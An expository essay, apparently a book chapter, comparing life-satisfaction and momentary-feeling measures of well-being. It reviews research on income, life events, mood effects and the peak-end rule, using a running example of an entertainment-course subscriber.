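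## The case for asking people how their lives are going

The woman who gave her month of entertainment a 9 gave her life a 7, the same as before the course. Someone who adds up pleasure would call the 7 a poor measurement, because fourteen hours of feeling better than neutral did not change it. Defenders of life evaluation see no error, because they think whether fourteen hours of comedy improve her life depends on what she wants from it, and that she is the person entitled to say.

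On this view, the question is partly who has the authority to judge her life. An observer who totals her slider readings applies a rule she never agreed to. A philosopher who asks whether her early struggles led anywhere also applies a standard that may not be hers. When she rates her own life, she can weigh the comedy against her job, her friends and her sister's illness as she thinks right.

### Satisfaction on the person's own terms

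In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that a life goes well for someone only if it goes well from her own point of view. A woman might write great novels, raise grateful children and find all of it pointless. Her life could be admirable and useful to other people, but on Sumner's account it isn't good for her. It would be good for her if she were satisfied with it, meaning that she judged it to meet her standards and found it fulfilling.

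A person's satisfaction with her life settles how well it is going only if it is authentic, which for Sumner means informed and autonomous. He describes a woman who is happy for a long time with a partner who is deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that her life had been going badly all along, or that the happiness was still worth having. Sumner accepts her verdict either way. A fact she doesn't know counts against her satisfaction only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. The autonomy requirement concerns standards imposed by other people. If a woman's family brought her up to believe that she deserved very little, her contentment with very little isn't fully her own judgment.

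Someone who adds up momentary pleasure needs neither condition. The discovery doesn't change how good the deceived woman's evenings felt, though it may make the following months miserable.

### From a theory to a questionnaire

Surveys can let people judge their lives by their own standards, though they can't easily check whether an answer is authentic. *The Negative Effect of Job Insecurity in the Virtuous Cycle* quotes the psychologist Ed Diener's definition of subjective well-being as "a person's cognitive and affective evaluations of his or her life". Diener's Satisfaction With Life Scale measures the cognitive part by asking how much people agree with five statements. *What does not kill you… mutates and tries again*, a study of personality and growth during the COVID-19 pandemic, used four of them, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over,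 I would change almost nothing". The statements don't mention health, money or pleasure, so a respondent can judge her life by whatever she cares about most, whether that is pleasure or her garden.

The psychology blog Replication Index objects to combining life satisfaction with good and bad feelings in a single index. Feelings matter most if pleasure is what makes a life good, while satisfaction reflects each person's own idea of a good life, so an average of the two has no clear meaning. Satisfaction also seems more closely tied to whether people want to change their lives. *The interplay of domain-and life satisfaction in predicting life events* reports that in earlier research satisfaction predicted this consistently, while feelings did so inconsistently.

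Since 2021, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending has let officials put a monetary value on a policy's effect on life satisfaction. The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change on a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year, and the guidance sets its value at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A scheme that raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by a tenth of a point for a year would be worth 1,000 × 0.1 × £13,000 = £1.3 million.

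This method gives citizens less authority than it appears to. Each person decides what goes into her own score, but the Treasury adds the scores across people and years and treats every point as equal, much as Edgeworth would have done with pleasure. The method also needs large numbers of people. The woman's sessions took up 14 of her roughly 450 waking hours that month. If she gave every hour the same weight, an extra point during the sessions would raise her monthly average by about 0.03, too little to show up in a whole-number answer.

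### How Kahneman changed his mind

When Kahneman proposed average momentary pleasure as the measure of objective happiness in 1999, he regarded general questions about satisfaction as a flawed way to measure the same thing. By 2005 he treated these questions as being about something else. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis distinguish the perspective people have on life while living it from the one they have when they think about it. They still warn that people who report past feelings must retrieve and then combine them, and can make mistakes at both steps. But a person's opinion of her life needn't be a report of her past feelings, and if it isn't, these mistakes don't make it wrong.

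In his 2010 lecture, Kahneman said that being happy in your life and being happy about your life are different concepts, and that the word "happiness" had come to cover too many things to be useful. The Marginalian (2011) quotes this and a passage in which he identifies with his remembering self and calls his experiencing self "a stranger".

Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives one reason for the change. About 12,000 people who entered selective American colleges in 1976 had rated how important it was to them to be very well off. Two decades later, those with high incomes were more satisfied with life than those with low incomes, by 0.57 points on a five-point scale among people who had called money essential, but by only 0.12 among people who had called it unimportant. He concluded that a concept of well-being can't ignore people's goals.

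In 2018 Daniel Kahneman told *Haaretz* that people want to be satisfied with "the story they tell about their lives", and don't really want to be happy in the sense he had studied. Frijters (2024), in *Happiness fast and slow*, describes this as a move from valuing fast evaluations to valuing slow ones, and as a break with mainstream economics and traditional utilitarianism.

This is plausible as a claim about what people want, but Kahneman meant his own example of the two toasters to show that what people choose may not be best for them. Inferring what is good for people from what they want requires a premise like Sumner's, that no standard is higher than a person's own informed view.

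### What money does to each score

The choice between the two scores would matter little if life evaluation were just a noisier measure of how people feel. Much of the debate over whether that is true concerns income.

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone poll of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents gave a ladder score and answered yes or no to whether they had felt enjoyment, sadness, worry, stress and other emotions during a lot of the previous day. Each doubling of income went with about the same gain in ladder score. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 steps higher on the ladder than people in the income band below, but their feelings were practically the same.

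College graduates also rated their lives higher on the ladder, by about half as much as people with high incomes did. But they reported almost the same level of good feelings as non-graduates, and more stress than other people in similar circumstances. The correlation between the ladder and every measure of feelings in the poll was weaker than 0.31. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

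Killingsworth used a more sensitive measure, asking participants many times to report their current feelings on a continuous scale. Their feelings improved with log income as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He suspected that the plateau in the earlier research came from its yes-or-no questions, because more than 80% of responses from people with higher incomes were already at the top of the scale. His volunteers were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

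Kahneman then joined his critic to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reexamined Killingsworth's data, separating the happier and unhappier people at each level of income. For the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. For people near the middle, it kept rising at about the same rate, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The telephone poll had distinguished miserable people from the rest, but not fairly happy people from very happy ones. Above $100,000, extra income does little to relieve unhappiness, perhaps because money can't do much about the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or depression.

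So the famous contrast was wrong for most people, and it is poor evidence that the two scores diverge. A smaller difference remains in Killingsworth's data, where log income correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction and at 0.09 with average feelings. It therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation between people in life satisfaction and less than 1% in average feelings. Noise is an unlikely explanation for this difference, since averaging many readings for each person should have made feelings the more precise measure. Both effects are small, and median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points out of 100.

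These studies also compare different people at different incomes, so they can't show how a raise would affect any one of them. Nor can they show whether extra satisfaction is worth having without extra pleasure. On Sumner's view, a woman who is proud of her salary is better off for it even if her ordinary afternoons feel no different, whereas on Bentham's view the pride counts only while she is feeling it.

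### Marriage, children and losing a job

Researchers learn more by following the same people through a change. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. They studied four family events, such as marriage and bereavement, and four work events, such as unemployment and retirement. Most of these events affected life evaluation more strongly than feelings, and more consistently across samples. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, point out that the two can also change at different rates and, after childbirth, in opposite directions. They caution that few long-running studies have tracked feelings.

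*The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared life satisfaction and feelings in the same people, using Australian household survey data from 2002 to 2016. It studied 18 kinds of event and tried to separate the effect of each from the effects of others that often accompany it. Marriage, childbirth and retirement raised life satisfaction without improving feelings overall. Any lift in feelings after a good event was gone within two years, while retirement and large financial gains continued to raise satisfaction. Separation, serious illness or injury, and large financial losses lowered both scores, and people didn't adapt to them in the period studied. No event improved both scores overall. The measure of feelings came from a health questionnaire that covers energy as well as mood, so it is a rougher guide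 to pleasure than Killingsworth's phone prompts.

Unemployment is the hardest case for relying on feelings alone. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Their satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and, on average, did not return to its old level even after they found new ones. Using the same German survey, Clark, Diener and colleagues also found little sign that men adapt to unemployment, although their results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce and widowhood. But Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues used experience sampling with jobseekers in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (2022) and found that entering unemployment had no immediate effect on feelings, even in the group whose life satisfaction fell.

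Andreas Knabe and colleagues suggested in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010) that unemployed people's days were about as pleasant as employed people's because, although they enjoyed the same activities less, they had more time for enjoyable ones and spent none of it at work. A minister who looked only at how pleasant people's days were might conclude that unemployment does little harm. Few unemployed people would agree, and it is hard to see why the minister should overrule them. A defender of momentary pleasure could reply that some of their dissatisfaction comes from stigma, which the minister could try to reduce, but the defender would then be conceding that something is wrong with unemployed people's lives beyond how their days feel.

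Adaptation can also look more complete than it is. People's life satisfaction tends to return to its earlier level within a few years of marrying. But in one study that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, similar people who stayed unmarried became less satisfied over the same years, so marriage may have kept the couples more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

### Moods, weather and the order of the questions

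All of this assumes that people have an opinion of their lives to report. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) casts doubt on that with two small experiments. In the first, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. In the second, interviewers called 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a better mood gave their lives higher ratings. But when the interviewer mentioned the weather first, rain no longer lowered the ratings. Once people had another explanation for feeling gloomy, they stopped taking it as a sign that their lives were going badly.

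Memories can have a similar influence. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of subjective well-being*, argue that the same event can raise or lower life satisfaction depending on how a person uses it. A woman who thinks of a wonderful holiday may count it among the good things in her life, or she may compare this week with it and feel worse off. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* reports that findings like these led some psychologists to conclude that people don't know how satisfied they are and construct an answer from whatever comes to mind.

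Larger studies have not supported the strong version of this claim. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of the interview and found no reliable effect on life satisfaction. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the influence of mood nine times, mostly with larger samples than the original experiments, and found small, often undetectable effects. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* draws on both lines of work and treats the influence of passing moods as slight. People's answers are also fairly stable. In a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, lasting influences accounted for 52% of the differences between people in life satisfaction, compared with 42% for feelings. If people were making up their answers on the spot, life satisfaction should have been less stable than feelings.

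Question order is a more serious problem. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the life question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Later studies have usually, though not always, found much weaker effects. Deaton reported that when Gallup asked Americans about politics just before the ladder question, their scores dropped by more than they had at the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Keeping the questions in the same order makes results comparable from year to year, but it doesn't show which order gets people's real opinions.

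### Low standards and chosen gratitude

An answer can be stable and sincere and still be a poor guide to how well someone's life is going. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that satisfaction depends on the standards people set and on which attitude they think they ought to take. Suppose two sisters have equally hard lives and agree on the facts about them. One rates her life an 8 because she thinks people should be grateful for what they have, while the other rates hers a 4 because she thinks such gratitude is an excuse for not trying. Neither is mistaken, but the four-point gap reflects their values. A policy that led the second sister to adopt the first's attitude would therefore look like a great success, even if her life stayed just as hard.

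Sumner's two conditions don't rule out the grateful sister, who knows the facts and has chosen her own attitude. Sumner could say that she is better off than her sister. That is easier to believe if the hardship is a dull job than if it is constant pain. In Kahneman and Deaton's poll, a headache the day before was associated with a loss of good feelings more than four times as large as the gain associated with a high income. On the ladder, the loss associated with a headache was smaller than the gain associated with a high income. Part of the contrast arises because the poll asked about headaches and feelings for the same day. Even so, a person can suffer a good deal without rating her life much lower.

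The woman's standards may also have shifted between her two ratings of 7, as the caviar eater's did with tuna. Anyone able to lower her hopes could raise her score without changing anything else in her life.

Feldman raises a different difficulty, which is that most people seldom think about their lives as a whole. If satisfaction requires an actual judgment, then a woman too absorbed in her work and children to make one isn't satisfied, however well things are going. If it requires only the judgment she would make if asked, the question may change her state of mind, because she may be content only until she takes stock. Surveys avoid the first problem by asking, but they describe people while they are taking stock, a small and possibly unusual part of their lives.

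### Keeping more than one score

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gave up looking for a single measure of well-being. He rejected any definition that ignores what people want, and also any that relies only on what they think about their lives and ignores how they feel while living them. He settled on a hybrid view in which the experiencing self and the remembering self both count, and neither can substitute for the other. The evidence supports him, since measuring only feelings can understate the harm of unemployment, and measuring only life evaluation can understate the harm of headaches.

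Some official bodies have taken the same approach. *Human-built environment interactions* cites a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, which the French president set up in 2008. The commission treated life satisfaction, happiness, good feelings such as pride and bad feelings such as worry as different aspects of well-being, and recommended measuring each separately. Britain's statistics office asks people how satisfied they are with life, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. It publishes the four results without averaging them.

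Four results alone don't determine which of two policies is better, however. Someone has to decide how much added anxiety is acceptable for a gain in satisfaction, and fixing that trade-off in advance creates a single score again. A government or a company could instead try to raise one score on condition that the others don't fall, and give priority to people who are suffering. Kahneman and Deaton took no position on which measure should guide policy, but they expected fewer objections to reducing misery than to making happy people happier.

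The entertainment course seems to pass that test, since none of the woman's scores fell. But suppose someone had also prompted her during the remaining three hours of each evening and found that her score had fallen from 5 to 4 because ordinary evenings now bored her. She would have lost 3 × 28 = 84 point-hours, six times the 14 she gained from the sessions, and the course would fail.

The subscriber might still want to continue. Perhaps the comedy is the only thing she and her teenage son enjoy together, and she would happily put up with some boredom for that. If the company showed her both sets of readings and she signed up again, someone who cared about her authority over her own life would have little reason to stop her. Her answer would apply only to her, so the company would have to ask the next subscriber the same question.

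## Is memory mistaken about past pleasure and pain?

People who choose by memory can go wrong if they have forgotten how things felt, or if they remember the moments but combine them badly. But someone who gives a mostly pleasant month a low rating may not have made a mistake, because they may never have been trying to add up its pleasure. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that record people's feelings during an episode and ask them about it afterwards.

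### Film clips

The film experiment with the sliding knob comes from *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993). The researchers chose twelve clips with no plot, six pleasant (such as a puppy playing with a flower and waves breaking on a beach) and six horrible. They made a short version of each from roughly its first third. Each of 32 students at the University of California, Berkeley, saw half of the clips short and half long. The students moved the knob as they watched each clip, then marked a line to rate it overall.

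The peak-end rule predicted these marks well. A combination of how the viewer felt at the most extreme moment and in the last ten seconds correlated with the overall mark at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for horrible ones. Length correlated with it at only 0.13 and 0.25, and controlling for the peak and the end reduced both figures to about zero. Longer horrible clips did get worse marks, but only because the viewers felt worse as they watched. Psychologists call it duration neglect when an episode's length has little effect of its own on how people rate it afterwards. The viewers knew that the long versions were longer, but guessed that they lasted about twice as long as the short ones, when the true figure was about three times.

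Two of the pleasant clips got lower ratings in their long versions. The clip of waves scored 51 out of 100 when it lasted 29 seconds and 45 when it lasted 100 seconds, even though the average viewer was still enjoying it at the end. Viewers who added up their pleasure would have rated the longer clip higher, but viewers who averaged it could have rated that clip lower, because their enjoyment had faded. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each viewer's average over the whole clip and found that it added no new information. So the experiment is good evidence that viewers weren't adding up their pleasure, but much weaker evidence that they were using the peak and the end instead of the average.

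In a second experiment, 96 other students watched the clips and then ranked them to help the researchers make the most pleasant tape for future viewers. Length again had little effect on the rankings. Students who learned of the task only after watching tended to rank the puppy above the waves, although the first group had enjoyed the waves much more. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that these students ranked the idea of a puppy rather than the film of one. If so, they made a mistake, because they were trying to pick what people would enjoy watching.

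### Cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials. Thirty-two male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, but then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. Half had the short trial first. They were expecting a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long one.

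The students had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, and in the long trial it fell by an average of 2.65 points over the last 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students, who felt little or no relief, split six to five in favor of the short one. In a repeat of the experiment without the live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

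A simplified calculation shows which rules fit this choice. Suppose discomfort was 8.4 for the whole first minute and then fell evenly to 5.7. Total discomfort is then 8.4 point-minutes in the short trial and 11.9 in the long one, so the sum favors the short trial. The peak-end rule and the plain average both favor the long trial, which scores about 7 on the first and about 8 on the second, while the short trial scores 8.4 on both. The students' choice therefore suggests that they didn't add up their discomfort, but it doesn't show that they ignored length or looked only at the worst and last moments. Kahneman accepted the point about length in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), which he wrote with two of his critics.

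The choice still looks like a mistake. Most of the students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and that its worst moment had been less cold. As a group they knew that it had lasted longer, but they made little use of this. One, after comparing the lengths, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." None mentioned any advantage of the long trial that could have made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any student, offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, would have turned it down to keep his hand in slowly warming water. They didn't test this, but their guess is hard to dispute.

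Charles Schreiber and Kahneman later reported similar choices with unpleasant sounds. They also found that length did affect the ratings when each listener heard sounds of many lengths, presumably because the variation drew attention to it.

### Colonoscopies with a gentler ending

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. The total pain patients remembered closely matched how much pain they had felt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and patients who had long procedures did not remember them as especially bad.

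Most of the patients had taken sedatives or painkillers, and the psychologist Dan Ariely and the economist George Loewenstein objected that these drugs can distort the sense of time. Kahneman replied that the patients still felt plenty of pain, with an average peak of 7.7 out of 10, and that a prompt every minute would have made it hard to lose track of time. The doctors, who had taken no drugs, also neglected the procedure's length when they judged how much pain a patient had suffered.

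*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a gentler ending makes patients remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant, in a randomized trial with 682 outpatients in Toronto. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, so that the procedure ended with mild discomfort. These patients rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group. They also remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9.

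The group averages don't show more total pain with the gentler ending, although it was meant to add pain while improving memory. Procedures with the gentler ending lasted an average of 27.6 minutes with an average pain rating of 3.5, compared with 26.8 minutes and 3.7 for the others. Multiplying duration by pain gives about 97 point-minutes with the gentler ending and 99 without it. The gentler ending must have added some discomfort, but the patients who had it reported slightly less pain before then, probably by chance. So the trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, but the patients with better memories weren't necessarily wrong to think they had suffered less.

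Patients' average pain also predicted the remembered rating well in this study, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment, 0.33 for the last three minutes and 0.10 for the procedure's length. Redelmeier and colleagues give no figure for the worst and last moments combined, which would have been the fairer comparison with the average.

They also checked billing records to see who returned for another colonoscopy, over a median of 5.3 years. Of the patients given the gentler ending, 53% returned, compared with 48% of those who weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the group without the gentler ending happened to include more patients with a previous colonoscopy or abnormal findings, who were more likely to return anyway. After adjusting for these differences and for the reason for the examination, the researchers estimated that the gentler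 ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%. The benefit seemed concentrated among patients with little other reason to return, 43% of whom came back with the gentler ending and 32% without it. This evidence is encouraging but fragile, because the simple comparison the trial was designed to make found no clear effect.

In *More pain or less?* (1996), the philosopher John Broome asked whether a doctor should prolong a painful procedure if doing so makes the patient judge it less bad. Kahneman and his coauthors on the cold-water experiment had raised this as a problem of informed consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. Yet most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again, and doctors usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description.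 With colonoscopies, the chance of an early diagnosis at the next visit may justify the extra discomfort anyway.

### When it makes sense to ignore length

People often have good reason to ignore how long an experience lasted when they judge it afterward (duration neglect). In their joint article, Ariely and colleagues agree that someone who asks "how painful was your colonoscopy?" usually wants to hear about the worst moment, not a total. But people describing a commute or a labor may mention its length first.

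Ariely and Loewenstein go further and argue that it is usually sensible to remember how good something was separately from how long it lasted. Suppose a guest who once spent ten nights at a hotel is deciding whether to return for a weekend. If she remembered only the total pleasure of her first stay, she would have to divide it by ten to work out how pleasant a night there was. Like a price per kilo, a rating that leaves out duration can be accurate without giving the total.

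They think that neglecting length leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next episode will be, can't control it, and could have predicted it from the last one. They consider this combination rare. Even colonoscopies may not meet all three conditions, because four experts they consulted thought the length of one procedure does little to predict the length of the patient's next. Kahneman thinks such choices are more common. In his view, people choose to repeat what they remember liking, and length hardly affects that choice unless something draws their attention to it.

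The three also disagree about what earlier volunteers thought they were rating. "Total pain" is hard to report, so some people may have given the typical level of pain instead, in which case their ratings followed a different standard and weren't mistaken. Kahneman points out that length also made little difference when students ranked film clips for a future tape, even though length plainly mattered there. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the students may have expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would run.

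Subscribers' neglect of length doesn't matter when the company compares versions of the entertainment course that all run for 28 half-hour evenings. But if the company is deciding whether to sell a two-week course or a four-week one, remembered ratings could favor the shorter course even if subscribers enjoy every extra evening of the longer one.

### Meals, holidays and ordinary weeks

Most experiences that people look back on are very different from pain controlled by a researcher. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from studies of many kinds of experience. They estimated a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's later ratings, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The result held across the conditions they examined. The peak and the end predicted ratings better than the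 beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, and the effect of the experience's length was close to zero. But the simple average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and the end.

The individual studies are more mixed than the pooled figure suggests. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, report that the peak-end rule held in a study of gifts and other goods. In a study of meals, people neglected length and preferred meals whose courses got better, but they gave no special weight to the peak and the end. The rule was not an especially good predictor for holidays of several days. In some experiments it failed when the task was easy, such as when people had no distractions or saw a series as a graph instead of a list of numbers. This suggests people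 rely on a few striking moments when there is too much to keep in mind.

Lim and colleagues' own experiment was an easy task of this kind. Sixty-six men looked at series of four photographs of women and rated their overall satisfaction with each series. The average of a man's earlier ratings of the four photographs predicted his overall rating better than the peak-end rule did, though the best and last photographs still had some extra influence.

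People may also remember good and bad feelings differently. The National Study of Daily Experiences, an American telephone survey, called people on seven evenings and asked how much of the time since the previous call they had felt each of 27 emotions. On the last evening, interviewers asked the same questions about the whole week. Among 1,812 people, the average of the seven days was by far the best predictor of the weekly answer. After accounting for that average, the last day had some extra influence on people's memory of good feelings, but the best day did not. For bad feelings, the worst day had extra influence, but the last day did not. The last day's effect may partly reflect people's mood during the final call, when they answered both sets of questions.

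People also scored bad feelings higher when asked about the whole week than when asked each day, 0.36 against 0.19 on a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 4 (all of the time). For good feelings the two scores were almost the same. Because the daily and weekly questions both asked how often a feeling had occurred, a different standard is harder to use as an explanation for this gap. Some of the gap is probably due to rounding. Someone who was a little angry on one day out of seven has to choose between "none of the time" and the next step up, and the higher answer may well be the more accurate one.

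The rule is also hard to apply to a week that mixes good and bad feelings, because the most intense day could be either the best or the worst. Fredrickson (2000) later called the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified" and suggested that the moments with the most personal meaning might dominate people's ratings. Ariely and colleagues give the example of a man who remembers a trip as the one when he proposed to his wife. He may have spent much of the trip sunburned and waiting for trains. If he still calls it wonderful, he is judging it by what it led to, much as Velleman would, rather than misremembering how those hours felt.

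### Rising trends and good endings

People like things to get better. When George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) asked people whether they would rather visit an annoying aunt or a good friend first, most preferred to see the aunt first. That is a choice about the future, and it needn't involve any error, because someone who sees the aunt first can look forward to seeing the friend, which makes the first visit more bearable.

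Ariely became interested in the order of pain while he was a long-term burn patient. He surveyed 18 staff at a burn center, and 89% believed that patients remember less pain when dressings are pulled off quickly, which makes the pain more intense but shorter. He suspected they were wrong. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), he pressed a small heated plate against the forearms of 20 volunteers for 10 or 14 seconds at a time, varying the temperature between 45 and 48°C. After each trial, they rated the pain as a whole. The table gives the average ratings for six of his heat patterns, rescaled so that each person's ratings had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

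| Temperature during the trial | Highest | Last | Pain rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48°C throughout | 48°C | 48°C | 58.3 |
| Rising from 45 to 48°C | 48°C | 48°C | 57.2 |
| 45°C for the first half, then rising to 48°C | 48°C | 48°C | 54.2 |
| 48°C for the first half, then falling to 45°C | 48°C | 45°C | 52.8 |
| Falling from 48 to 45°C | 48°C | 45°C | 43.8 |
| Falling to 45°C by halfway, then staying there | 48°C | 45°C | 38.5 |

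The steadily rising and steadily falling patterns contain the same amount of heat, but volunteers rated the rising one 13 points more painful. The peak-end rule can explain this difference, since the rising pattern ends hotter, but the sum and average of the temperatures can't. The rule doesn't explain the last three rows, where the patterns have the same highest and last temperatures but the ratings differ by up to 14 points. Volunteers rated the heat less painful when it had eased off earlier, so the whole second half of the trial seems to have mattered, not just its final moment.

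It is hard to say whether people respond to the trend itself or only to where it ends. In Ariely's experiment, every pattern that ended hotter than its mirror image had also risen to get there, and he notes that his data can't separate the two. The best clue is in the first two rows, where constant heat at 48°C hurt barely more than heat that reached 48°C only at the end, although the constant pattern delivered much more heat overall. Either the rise made the pain worse, or the volunteers adapted to the constant heat and felt it less. If they adapted, the trend affected the pain itself, and their memories may have been accurate. The cold-water experiment can't separate the trend from the ending either, because the long trial both improved and ended less painfully.

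Among these trials, longer ones got slightly higher pain ratings when the temperature changed during the trial, but length made no clear difference when the temperature stayed constant at 46°C or more. The ending can therefore strongly affect a rating even when people don't neglect length entirely.

Whether people treat something as an ending also depends on what they expect to come next. In an earlier study by Fredrickson, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Among those who believed they wouldn't meet again, people's view of the relationship closely matched how they had felt in the last session. Those who expected to meet again showed no such match. The last session was equally recent for both groups, so recency alone can't explain why endings influence how people judge an experience.

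### Breaking an experience into parts

Interrupting an experience gives it more endings, which can weaken the effect of the final one. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) played annoying sounds to 54 students. Each sequence contained the same amount of noise, but some got louder toward the end and others got quieter. When the noise was continuous, students rated the sequences that ended by getting louder 81 out of 100 for annoyance on average, and those that ended by getting quieter 51. When five-second silences broke up the noise, the ratings were 74 and 59, about half the original difference.

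Asking students to rate their annoyance as they listened also weakened the effect, by about a third. A second experiment found the same two results for something people wanted more of. This time, 120 students watched the value of an imaginary stock portfolio rise or fall and rated how satisfied they were with their performance as investors.

Ariely and Zauberman suggest that when one part of an experience ends, people keep an overall score for that part and forget its shape. They then more or less average the scores for the parts. Suppose the moments of an experience rate 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and people score any single stretch halfway between its average and its last value. Scored as one piece, the experience gets (6.5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.75, and the same experience in reverse gets 5.25. If it is split into three pairs and people average the three scores, the rising version gets 6.75 and the falling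 version 6.25. If it is split into six pieces, both get 6.5.

A break could make memory more or less accurate, depending on what the person is asked. Ratings given with breaks are closer to the truth when the question is how annoying a noise was on average. But when the question is how well a portfolio is doing, a customer whose portfolio rose has some reason to be happier than one whose portfolio fell, even if both had the same average value over the period, because she now has more money.

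The entertainment course is split into 28 evenings, almost a day apart, and the woman uses a slider during each one. Both features should bring her rating of the month closer to its average, though maybe not all the way, because a course with a final week and a grand finale still feels like a single experience with an ending. A company could ask about each evening separately to find out how good they were, but it would do better to ask once, after the last evening, if it wanted a high score.

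### Unusual profiles

The meta-analysis found that the plain average and the peak-end score predict ratings about equally well. Two measures can do that while being right about different cases, but there are reasons to expect these two to agree most of the time. Lim and colleagues report earlier work showing that they coincide when some people have better experiences than others throughout, and when feelings carry over from one moment to the next. Someone who enjoys most of a dinner, for example, will probably enjoy its best and last moments too. If most episodes are like that, it makes little practical difference whether people rate an episode by its average or by its peak and end.

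The two rules can disagree sharply about half an hour that somebody has designed. On the woman's slider, where 5 is neutral, compare three programs:

- 7 for the whole half hour: the average is 7 and the peak-end score is 7.
- 5 for 29 minutes and 10 for the last minute: the average is about 5.2 and the peak-end score is 10.
- 8 for 27 minutes and 4 for the last three: the average is 7.6 and the peak-end score is 6.

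Few comedies would produce the second or third pattern by accident. But software that tries thousands of programs and keeps the ones with the highest peak-end scores would not make the first 29 minutes enjoyable if that required any sacrifice elsewhere. Software that maximizes the average would select a sour ending if it came with one more point of pleasure beforehand. Both would tend to select programs on which the two scores disagree, even though the scores had agreed on nearly everything people watched before.

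Real viewers might not give the second program a 10. The studies behind the 0.58 correlation mostly didn't include profiles like it, and if viewers also give some weight to the average, the trick will work less well than calculated. But software that learns from real ratings doesn't need the right theory, because it can keep whatever gets a high rating.

The woman's month already has an unusual profile. Her slider ratings averaged 6, and she gave the month a 9. If she had chosen her own evenings, the 9 would have been fair evidence that most of them were good. It is much weaker evidence because a company arranged the month around its final night.

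## Does lasting pleasure require ever stronger stimulation?

The woman's slider ratings averaged 6 in both the first and last weeks of the course, although the company made the material stronger every Monday. Perhaps she adapted, and her ratings would have fallen below 6 if the material had stayed the same. Or perhaps louder music and bigger prizes never added to her pleasure. The first explanation would be worse for the company. If her pleasure depended on how far each evening exceeded what she had come to expect, the company would have to keep strengthening the material just to keep her ratings at 6.

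### Gambling with a happiness slider

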